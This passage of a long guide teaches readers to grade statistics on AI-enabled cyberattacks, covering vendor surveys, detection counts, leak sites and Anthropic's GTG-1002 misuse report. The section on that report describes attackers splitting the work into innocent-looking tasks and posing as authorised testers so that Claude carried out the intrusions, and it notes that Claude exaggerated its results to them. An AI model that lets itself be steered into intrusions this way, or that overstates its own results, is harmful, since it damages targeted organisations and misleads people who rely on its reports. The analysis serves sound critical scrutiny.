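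A false suspicion rate of 60% is high, and a lower rate leads to a very different conclusion. The figures in the table are worked backwards from Proofpoint's 65%, which is treated for simplicity as the share of victims who reported AI.

| AI present: victims recognise it | AI absent: victims suspect it anyway | True share of attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
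| 70% | 10% | 92% |

The survey could therefore greatly overstate the use of AI or considerably understate it. Proofpoint could narrow the range by comparing some answers with investigators' reports on the same attacks. It could also put the question to organisations hit by ransomware in 2019. Criminals did not have chatbots then, so nearly every "yes" would be a false suspicion.

Even if every victim answered accurately, the survey couldn't show whether AI helps attackers overall, because it covers only attacks that succeeded. If AI improved some attackers' emails and ruined others', the ruined ones would mostly have failed, and their targets would not be in the sample. Victims could then truthfully report that AI had helped their attackers, even if it hurt as many attackers as it helped.

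Another of the survey's figures is reported in two ways that mean different things. According to Proofpoint's summary, 47% of incidents began with a malicious link, while Palmer reports that 47% involved one at some point. Palmer also reports that 46% involved a malicious attachment and 36% the theft of login details. The three figures add up to 129%, so they can't all describe how attacks began, and Palmer's wording is probably safer.

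### Surveys of losses

Surveys that ask how much money victims lost are even easier to distort. Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A researcher who surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses for a population of 200 million has to multiply every answer by 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate.

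In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two of the answers, one of them a claimed loss of $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". Keeping those two would have added $37.3 billion to its $15.6 billion estimate. Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because a respondent can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report a loss below zero.

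Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median, which is the middle loss when all losses are ranked by size. In one set of complaints to American authorities, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, so a few very large cases accounted for most of the total. If a vendor estimates the cost of AI-enabled fraud and publishes only the mean, a reader can't tell whether it reflects losses across thousands of victims or a few very large ones.

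A figure like Proofpoint's 65% is safer in this respect, because each respondent counts only once. Two of the paper's other warnings do apply to surveys about AI. One is about questions that respondents can't answer. Some of the surveys asked victims how much the thief had gained, and in the 2006 survey the median answer was $500, although the median victim had lost nothing.

Surveys can also overstate how common rare events are. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be invented, and a larger sample won't fix this. Victims may also be more likely to respond than everyone else. If they are five times as likely to answer, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is. These problems matter more for a survey of how many companies have lost money to a cloned voice than for one that asks ransomware victims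 for their views on AI.

Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that doesn't disclose its methods. Their colleague Adam Shostack wanted to make a small exception for some surveys in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011), although he had co-written a book calling security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence. The strict rule seems right for sums of money, where one bad answer can ruin the total. It is a little too harsh for percentages, because a grader can sometimes estimate from the question alone how wrong the answers could be.

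### Counting detections

The vendor CrowdStrike gets its data from software running on customers' machines, so it doesn't need to ask victims anything. The best-known AI figure in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) is an 89% increase, from 2024 to 2025, in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". CrowdStrike's press release (2026) changed this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in its headline, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

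A group that uses AI may not use it in every attack, so a count of attacks by such groups can include some that involved no AI. A chart in CrowdStrike's report gives the rise in incidents for four groups, including 134% for PUNK SPIDER, the gang behind the Akira ransomware. Elsewhere in the report, 134% is the rise in all of PUNK SPIDER's observed intrusions, of which there were 198 in 2025. The chart therefore almost certainly includes every observed intrusion by the gang, whether or not analysts found that AI was used.

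CrowdStrike bases the label on its reporting that PUNK SPIDER used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to steal passwords from backup systems, and probably used scripts from the Chinese model DeepSeek to destroy evidence. But the growth in the gang's intrusions would be 134% whether it ran such scripts in five of the 198 or in all of them. The withdrawn MIT paper counted ransomware in the same way, with much weaker evidence for its labels.

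Counting by group is more reasonable if AI is part of nearly everything the group does. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, another of the four, places North Koreans in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Its members use AI to invent applicants, manage several accounts at once and do the work once hired. The group's growth rate still depends on the period measured. An infographic from CrowdStrike (2025) shows the number of organisations it had infiltrated rising 220%, to more than 320, while the chart in the 2026 report shows its incidents rising 109%. The two figures cover different twelve-month periods and possibly use different units, so both could be correct.

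CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attacks behind the 89% increase, so readers can't tell whether attacks rose from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900, or how much of the increase came from one very active gang.

A count of detections can also rise when the rate of attacks doesn't. Suppose each customer of Tallow Security, the invented vendor, faces exactly as many AI-assisted attacks this year as last year. Tallow has 20% more customers, which raises its count by 20%. Its analysts now recognise AI in 65% of the cases instead of 50%, which raises the count by another 30%. Tallow has also started to include emails that a chatbot only translated, which adds another 21%.

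1.20 × 1.30 × 1.21 = 1.89

Tallow would record an 89% increase, although no customer was in more danger than before. It could avoid this by reporting attacks per thousand customers and applying the same definition and detection methods to both years.

It is unclear how far this applies to CrowdStrike. In 2025 the company extended its threat-hunting service to data from other companies' products, so its analysts could see more than before. CrowdStrike warns in the methodology note for a later report, covering July 2025 to June 2026, that a statistic may come from the whole period or only from certain dates within it. The company could therefore choose which dates to count, and readers couldn't check that choice.

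It also helps to compare the 89% increase in attacks by groups labeled as using AI with the trend among other attackers. CrowdStrike recorded a 38% increase in intrusions linked to China and a 35% increase in victims named online by ransomware gangs, so many attackers were busier in 2025, though 89% is still well above both figures. AI might explain the difference by letting a gang attack more often. But a gang that attacks more often also leaves more evidence, so analysts are more likely to catch it using AI and label it as an AI user.

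Groups that CrowdStrike knows to have used AI became much more active in 2025, and that matters to a company that PUNK SPIDER might attack. But the 89% figure doesn't measure the growth of AI-enabled attacks. CrowdStrike's own analysts were more restrained than the headline. They judged that AI had mainly improved existing techniques and had not created new kinds of attack.

### Counting names on leak sites

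Many ransomware gangs run leak sites, where they name victims and threaten to publish stolen data unless the victims pay. Anyone can count the names, so leak sites are a popular source of statistics. In its 2026 report, the vendor Fortinet counted 7,831 victims for 2025, up 389% from about 1,600 in its previous report. In its press release, Fortinet (2026) described a surge in AI-enabled crime as "contributing to" the rise.

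The smaller number is the suspicious one, because *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, from another vendor, Check Point Research, counted 1,270 new victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2024 alone. If the other quarters were similar, the total for 2024 was about 5,100, and Fortinet's 7,831 would be a rise of about 54%. That is far below 389%, as are the 25% rise in Check Point's counts between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 and CrowdStrike's full-year figure of 35%.

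Fortinet's count for 2025 looks much more plausible than its earlier one, because Check Point found about 1,600 victims in each of the second and third quarters. The earlier count probably covered fewer sites or used a narrower definition. If so, most of the 389% increase reflects growth in Fortinet's data collection.

The US government's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), part of ODNI, also uses leak sites. In the method notes to *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, CTIIC cautions that it keeps refining its figures for earlier periods as it collects more data. A careful analyst therefore recounts both years with current data before calculating a growth rate. CTIIC also warns that leak sites and criminal forums often inflate the reporting. Gangs can list victims they never attacked or relist old ones. The count can also be too low, because victims who pay quickly may never appear.

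Even an accurate count of victims would not link the rise to AI, because posts on leak sites name the victim and the gang but not the tools the gang used. Fortinet points to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots marketed to criminals, and BruteForceAI, which guesses passwords. These tools are on sale, but that doesn't show that gangs used them against any of the 7,831 victims.

Some of the other evidence fits the claim poorly. According to TechInformed, Fortinet also recorded a 22% fall in brute-force password guessing and a 45% fall in scanning for targets. It recorded 25% more attempts to exploit software flaws. AI could still be involved, since a better tool might need fewer guesses, but easier automation would more obviously have increased all three. CrowdStrike found that forum users discussed WormGPT far less often than ordinary commercial models such as ChatGPT. But it also identified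 two kinds of ransomware whose encryption had flaws specific to WormGPT's templates. Those flaws are evidence that WormGPT helped to make some ransomware, though they don't show how much.

The claimed link to AI became stronger as others repeated it. *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, changed Fortinet's "contributing to" to "causes". The entry labels its text as AI-generated and includes a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. But a reader who sees only "OECD" beside the figure could easily take it for the finding of an intergovernmental body.

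Growth has since been much slower than the rate Fortinet reported. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 victims in the quarter, the second-highest first-quarter total on record, and described the long growth trend as stabilising. Leak sites are good evidence that ransomware was a very large problem in early 2026.

### What incident responders find

Incident responders can often establish how an attacker got in, so their figures are a useful check on the others.

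Verizon's annual breach report pools cases from many contributors. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon also said that AI was cutting the time attackers needed from months to hours.

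Others then combined the two statements. The full headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), published by Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, places AI-assisted attacks in 31% of recent breaches. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* makes the same mistake in its headline. The 31% covers all exploitation of software flaws, including by attackers who have never used AI. TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* cites another figure from the report, that threat actors applied AI across an average of 15 attack techniques. This figure measures how widely those attackers used AI and can't be converted into a share of breaches.

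Mandiant's figure for exploited flaws is almost the same, at 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. But Kutscher notes that flaws had been the most common way for attackers to get in for six years running, so they already ranked first in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. AI therefore can't be why they first took the lead, though it could have helped them keep it.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a ransomware gang. In Mandiant's data, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the gang's malware during the break-in, so that everything is ready when the gang connects. Without this explanation, a reader could easily attribute the drop to AI.

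The mean-and-median test also applies to Mandiant's estimate that the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw was minus seven days. Kutscher infers from this that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, which may be true, but the mean alone doesn't establish it. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean would be minus seven days and the median ten days, even though only one of the ten attacks came before the patch.

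The responders' figures on how attackers get in are also very different from Proofpoint's. Email phishing accounted for only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, while Proofpoint's respondents reported malicious links in 47% of attacks. Different definitions could explain much of the gap. Proofpoint asked only about ransomware, and a malicious link can appear in an advertisement as well as an email. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by someone else, which may itself have started with a link. Still, a company relying on one source could make a different choice from a company relying on the other when deciding whether to spend its money on email filters, which Proofpoint sells, or faster patching.

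Responders' data also have limits. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) explains that the company, which sells products that find unpatched flaws, contributed data on exploitation to Verizon's report, so the report isn't free of vendors' interests. Verizon's and Mandiant's reports also both describe 2025. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest frontier models, and Mandiant's cautious judgement about AI's role in 2025 is likewise weak evidence about the end of 2026.

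### Selena Larson's objection

A more recent challenge came from Selena Larson, Proofpoint's principal threat researcher, at a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports that she called the idea that access to AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense".

Larson gave two examples. A group that Proofpoint calls TA4903 used to send sophisticated emails that impersonated US government bodies. Since it adopted AI, its emails often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text. Its fake websites now look alike, which makes them easier to spot. In August, attackers had language models use patch notes to write code that would exploit BlueMoon, a chain of three browser flaws. The code often misbehaved and was so noisy that defenders could easily identify the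 attempts.

This is hard to reconcile with the same company's finding, published four months earlier, that AI made attacks more effective for 65% of victims. Both could be true, because Larson's team sees attacks that fail, while the survey covered only attacks that worked. The talk is also somewhat more credible because Larson had little commercial reason to play down a danger that the employer's marketing emphasizes.

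But Larson's evidence has a selection problem too, because analysts recognise AI most easily when it has gone wrong. Suppose attackers run 100 phishing campaigns with AI, of which 20 are sloppy and 80 are polished. If analysts noticed the AI in 18 of the sloppy campaigns and 8 of the polished ones, 69% of the 26 AI campaigns they knew about would be sloppy, compared with a true share of 20%. Larson's examples show that AI can lower the quality of attacks, but not how often it does.

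The 2026 evidence on exploitation is a harder test for the sceptical view. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for flaws with published working attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China, VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA, attacked within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure.

The 88% is a share of observed exploitation, not of flaws, so one heavily attacked flaw could account for most of it. CrowdStrike's announcement also gives no earlier figure for comparison. The same two groups had needed only two days to exploit a major flaw in December 2025, when CrowdStrike attributed the speed of Chinese groups to dedicated staff who monitor new disclosures. A well-staffed group and a group with good AI would both be fast, so speed alone can't distinguish them.

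The better evidence that AI contributes comes from Larson, a sceptic who has little reason to concede the point unless it is true. The BlueMoon attackers used language models to turn patch notes into attack code, even if the code was bad. Larson also accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns, and that it makes flaws defenders already know about faster and easier to exploit.

The disagreement is partly about what "better" means. If it means more skilful, Larson's examples are fair evidence against the idea that AI automatically turns a poor hacker into a good one. But a company that takes a week to install patches is worse off if attack code arrives on the first day, even if the code is clumsy. Larson's broader remark that AI "generally doesn't really matter" to defenders is too strong, because they may need the same defences as before but have less time to put them in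 place.

### Eight questions for any percentage

A grader can check a published figure against these questions or send them to the company that produced it. A missing answer is a reason to give the figure less weight.

1. **What did they count?** Attacks, victims, gangs and survey answers are different things, and headlines often swap one for another.
2. **What is the percentage a share of?** Ask who could not have been in that total, such as organisations that fought off the attack.
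3. **How many cases are there?** An increase from two to six is a 200% rise.
4. **How did they decide that AI was involved?** Logs of requests to a model are much better evidence than an analyst's impression of an email, and a label on the whole gang may reveal nothing about a particular attack.
5. **How often would that method be wrong?** Ask about both errors, finding AI where there was none and missing it where it was present. If nobody has tested the method, try several plausible error rates and see how far the answer moves.
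6. **Was the counting the same in both periods?** For any growth rate, ask about new customers, better detection, wider definitions and whether anyone recounted the earlier year.
7. **Could a few cases account for the result?** For an average, ask for the median. For a total, ask for the largest cases.
8. **What happened where AI was not involved?** If attacks without AI grew just as fast, or succeeded just as often, AI probably doesn't explain the change.

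## Grading an AI lab's report of misuse

An AI lab that reports misuse of its model can answer some of these questions better than any vendor, but almost nobody else can check its answers.

In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. Volexity published technical traces of the attacks so other companies could look for them, but it had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. The Stack quotes Volexity as cautioning that no single clue is conclusive. A lab, by contrast, knows that its model took part. But it is judging its own product, and its evidence is in private logs, which leave out anything the attacker did by hand or with a competitor's model.

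### The GTG-1002 report

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write programs and run commands on a computer. Two months later the company described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's full account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. They told Claude they were security professionals running authorised tests. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke into networks and sorted the stolen data.

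The report makes four claims that need separate grades: that the group targeted about 30 organisations, that it broke into a handful of them, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

### Targets and break-ins

Anthropic did not name the targets but described them as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The attackers had to tell Claude whom to attack, so Anthropic was well placed to count the targets.

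Anthropic was less well placed to count the break-ins. It wrote that its investigators had "validated" a handful but did not explain how. The method matters because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who relied on Claude's summaries would have counted some break-ins that never happened. Stolen records in the logs would be much better evidence, and Anthropic does describe Claude extracting data from one technology company. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage*, a summary on a news aggregator, puts the number of breaches at four.

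People who repeat such reports often describe targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by stating that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. In an unrelated case, the Free Press Journal reported that the US Justice Department had to correct a press release that described every targeted agency as a victim, although only some had been compromised.

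### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic has given this figure in several versions. Besides the full report, it published a shorter web post under the same title. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, also testified under oath at a December 2025 congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Version | What AI did 80 to 90% of |
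|---|---|
| Full report | "All tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
| Web post | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | The work that previously required people |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

These measures could give very different results. The full report gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore did between 86% and 99% of the work in both, measured by time. Its share of the important decisions would be much lower, because people decided when to attack and what to steal.

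The written testimony gives the clearest version of the estimate, since a share of tasks could at least be counted. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or define what counted as one. The report bases the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", without giving the underlying counts.

The logs can also overstate Claude's share of the work because they miss what people did elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that building the attack program was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, and they may have done some of that outside the logs. Suppose the logs show 100 tasks, of which Claude did 85. If people did another 60 tasks that the logs don't show, Claude's share falls to 85 out of 160, or 53%.

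Anthropic also treats the speed of the requests as proof that Claude worked autonomously. Several requests a second rule out a person typing each one, but they don't show how much Claude decided for itself. An ordinary program can send requests just as fast, and the attackers' program managed the move between stages. Anthropic's description of Claude choosing which stolen passwords to try where is better evidence, but outsiders can't see the logs behind it.

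The web post originally gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report already had the lower rate, so this looks like a mistake in the summary rather than in the investigation. Lee's SANS article *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written after the December hearing, repeats the wrong figure. It also describes the targets as American, whereas Graham's written testimony describes them as foreign governments and global companies.

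Lee also writes that people intervened only four to six times in the entire campaign. Anthropic's estimate was four to six important decisions "per hacking campaign", and its full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If Anthropic meant that here, 30 targets could have required 120 to 180 decisions, though attacks that failed early would have needed fewer.

### The evidence for Chinese sponsorship

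The November report asserted Chinese state sponsorship without giving reasons, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. Klein and Graham later gave some. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday. Klein added that there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

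The overlap in servers could be strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Office hours are weaker evidence, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share China's time zone, and anyone who wanted to frame China could keep the same hours. The holiday would narrow the list of possible countries, but neither Klein nor Graham named it. China had no national public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found within about ten days of detecting the campaign in mid-September. The logs may cover a longer period than the attacks, or the holiday may have been a minor one. A grader could settle this by asking Anthropic for the date of the holiday.

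Even good evidence that the operators were in China wouldn't show that the state employed them. Anthropic's latest misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Hunan province, who targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

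Some critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would more naturally build something in-house, and suggested that this one wanted publicity. Anthropic's 2026 report weakens that objection because it describes a group linked to Russian intelligence that also used Claude extensively. State-linked spies do seem willing to risk detection to use a capable model.

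In 2025 Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but its September 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The second phrase may just be looser writing, but a grader who quotes the first should also mention the second.

### The missing indicators

The most common complaint about the report was that it contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, thought their absence suggested that Anthropic did not want anyone to check its claims, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer. The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who listed what such a report would normally contain, including domain names, file hashes and the attackers' tools. Anthropic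 gave only the types of tools used, such as network scanners and password crackers, and did not name the specific ones.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI labs. If so, some outsiders were able to check part of Anthropic's account. None appears to have published a result, but this is only weak evidence against the claims. The attackers might never have used the other labs' models, and the agreements might restrict what the recipients can publish.

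Public indicators would have helped readers check some of the claims. If a company had found one of the attackers' servers in its own logs, that would have supported the account of the targets and perhaps the link to China. File hashes would have been less useful, because the group relied mainly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use. Neither kind of indicator would have shown how much of the work Claude did.

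Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for more direct evidence on that question. She wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed, and she suggested publishing prompts and code samples. Anthropic could have answered part of this with a table listing each task, whether the model or a person did it, and whether it worked.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives, not its evidence. Meta also had an interest, since it released open models.

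### What later sources added

Several official-looking documents now describe the campaign, but they trace back to Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cites the company's report, though its headline uses the more cautious description "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. Its list of techniques closely follows Anthropic's account and cites one source throughout. Anthropic, Congress and MITRE therefore count as one source, since all three accounts rest on Anthropic's logs.

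Graham's testimony added reasons for blaming China and an estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. The oath makes a deliberate falsehood less likely, but an honest witness can still pass on a colleague's mistake. No victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence.

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues described GTG-1002 again in their study of banned accounts. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100 and wrote that it had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The 2025 report did not use the term "critical infrastructure" for the victims. The term may be a new label rather than a more serious finding, because the US government's list of critical infrastructure sectors includes chemicals, financial services, information technology and government services, which covers every kind of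 target in the original report. Guru and colleagues also write in one place that Anthropic disrupted the campaign in November 2025. Anthropic published its report that month, but by its own earlier account it had banned the accounts in September.

### The doubts about autonomy, a year later

Other critics doubted that AI could have done so much. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models do things "that nobody else can". The article also described long chains of automated work with so little human help as still elusive.

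This had some basis at the time. The Record noted that an earlier study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University had found that almost no popular model could attack a network of several machines on its own. But the evidence was already mixed, since researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack.

By late 2026 the general doubt is no longer reasonable. Anthropic's September report describes a theft in which suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic is again the source, but evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, including the malware-writing agents that Sophos found, the school attack that Bitdefender investigated and the ransomware operation run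 entirely by a language model.

Because of these cases, the claim that Claude did most of the work in September 2025 needs less evidence than it seemed to need then. They don't prove the claim, since models were weaker at the time. Suppose a sceptic in 2025 gave it a 20% chance before reading the report, and the report had a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic should have ended at 50%. Someone who now starts at 60%, because similar attacks have become familiar, would reach 86% from the same report.

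Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Automation can still help an attacker by allowing many more attempts. Suppose an operator working by hand attacks three organisations a month and breaks into one. With AI, the same operator attacks 30 and breaks into four. The success rate falls from 33% to 13%, but there are four times as many victims.

The critics were on firmer ground about the missing evidence. Nothing published since shows how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%.

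### The 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues has a different weakness. It covers hundreds of cases, but a lab chose them and scored them on its own scale. The main finding is that, over the year to March 2026, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half to about 56% in the second.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic's automated systems or investigators noticed and that the company banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers then kept only those whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify under ATT&CK. They summarized each account and identified the techniques from the summaries.

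Each account received a score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues add these parts rather than multiply them. Suppose each part can contribute up to 33 points, and a user scores 30 for threat, 30 for the model's help and 0 for harm. Adding gives 60, while multiplying would give 0. Adding makes sense for a lab that wants to catch someone who has written malware but not yet released it. It also means that an increase in high-scoring accounts doesn't necessarily reflect more successful attacks, and the researchers say explicitly that the score doesn't predict success.

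The study also acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. This is plausible because the second half of the study began at about the time Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, and Anthropic improved its systems for detecting malicious cyber activity after that discovery.

The change in the ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts shows how large this effect would have to be. The ratio rose from about 0.50 in the first half (33.5 to 66.5) to about 1.28 in the second (56.1 to 43.9).

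1.28 / 0.50 ≈ 2.5

If attackers had not changed, the riskier accounts would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change for six months. Better detection probably explains some of the rise, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. Guru and colleagues did find more activity that typically happens inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts rose 8.9% and automated copying of data out of the network rose 6.2%, while malware development and similar preparation fell 12%. These changes support the claim that attackers were moving towards live operations, but they are small compared with the jump of 23 percentage points. The jump may have been so large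 because many accounts had scores just below the line for medium risk, and a small increase pushed them over it. Average scores for each half would show whether this happened.

It is also unclear whether the 832 are accounts or actors. The study uses the two terms almost interchangeably, but Graham testified that GTG-1002 ran a network of many accounts. If the researchers counted those accounts separately, a single group could have added many high-risk cases to the second half.

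One of the study's headline findings is that the *number* of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but Guru and colleagues support this with a rising *share* of risky accounts. That share could rise even if the number of attackers fell. A fair version of the finding is that, among the banned accounts Anthropic could describe in detail, its researchers considered a larger proportion risky in the second half of the year than in the first.

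### What labs disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses several complaints about its 2025 report. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the newer report includes indicators of compromise and detailed case studies, unlike similar reporting by OpenAI. According to a news report carried by WDBO, it also contains samples of malicious code and prompts, which are part of what Easterly had asked for.

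The report still gives no overall figures for misuse, as Martin points out, and Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical". The report found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations described, but Anthropic chose those operations because they were notable or new, so the finding doesn't show what most attackers do with Claude, let alone with other models.

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI classified attackers' behaviour using the ATT&CK framework and judged some of the malware they were developing to be of low to medium maturity, according to The Stack. That judgement is useful because a lab can truthfully report that criminals wrote malware with its model even if the malware was poor.

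Google can observe both the misuse of its Gemini models and the attacks on victims, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches. At the December 2025 hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, testified that its analysts had found malware that used language models during attacks to write scripts or disguise its own code. Hansen called this "nascent". Claims about malware are easier to check than claims about conversations, because other companies may find copies of the same program.

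Microsoft provided the closest thing to outside confirmation of a lab's misuse report. In July 2026 it described attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, which it linked to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In September Anthropic reported that the group behind these attacks had used Claude. Microsoft's investigation supports the account of the intrusions and, to some extent, the attribution. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Anthropic published later and cited Microsoft's work. Microsoft's investigation also provides little evidence of how much of the work AI did, which only Anthropic could see.

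David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, responded to the September report by warning that companies will stop publishing such material if nobody rewards or requires it. His warning is a good reason not to treat disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't justify raising a claim's grade. A lab can deserve credit for publishing a figure even if the evidence for it is weak.

### Grades for the GTG-1002 claims

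Anthropic's letter grade should vary with the subject. It gets a B on what its users asked Claude to do. It has direct access to their instructions, and nothing published since has contradicted its account of them, but the error about speed and an earlier overstatement leave some doubt. In 2024 its security chief claimed that a Claude model could find complex software flaws, but the model appeared to have invented the flaw in the published example, according to The Stack. Anthropic gets a C on break-ins and attribution, which depend partly on things outside its logs.

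| Claim | Grade | Main reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 organisations | B2 | The attackers gave Claude the targets | Targets finding the attackers' servers in their own logs |
| It broke into a handful of them | C2 | Anthropic checked the results, but by an unstated method | A statement from a victim |
| AI did most of the hands-on work | B2 | Anthropic saw the work, and later attacks make it plausible | An outside review of the logs |
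| AI did 80 to 90% of the work | F6 | No definition, no counts and no record of measuring this accurately | A list of tasks and who did each one |
| The Chinese state sponsored the group | C3 | Reasonable clues, with the strongest evidence unpublished | A government's findings from separate evidence |

People tend to choose B2 by habit, so the two B2s need some defence. Neither claim can get a 1 without independent confirmation. A 3 would be too low for either, because the claim that AI did most of the hands-on work now agrees with evidence from several other companies, and the number of targets is a simple count of something the lab could see.

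Despite the F6 grade, the true figure could be between 80 and 90% on some reasonable definition. But a policymaker who needs to know whether AI can carry out most of an intrusion can rely on the broader claim and leave the percentage out.

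## Grading research results and claims with withheld evidence

Misuse reports describe what an attacker did, but many other threat claims start with researchers who build a prototype or test a model to find out what an attacker could do. Their results are often easier to check than a report of a crime, unless they withhold the evidence, as two AI labs and the US government did with an important discovery in December 2026.

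### Capability, use and prevalence

A claim about an AI-enabled threat may concern capability (a model can do something in a test), use (someone has done it in an attack), or prevalence (it is now common). One good experiment can establish capability, and one well-documented case can establish use. Establishing prevalence requires counting how many attacks in a known set involved it. A headline like "AI ransomware has arrived" could mean any of the three, so readers often assume the strongest.

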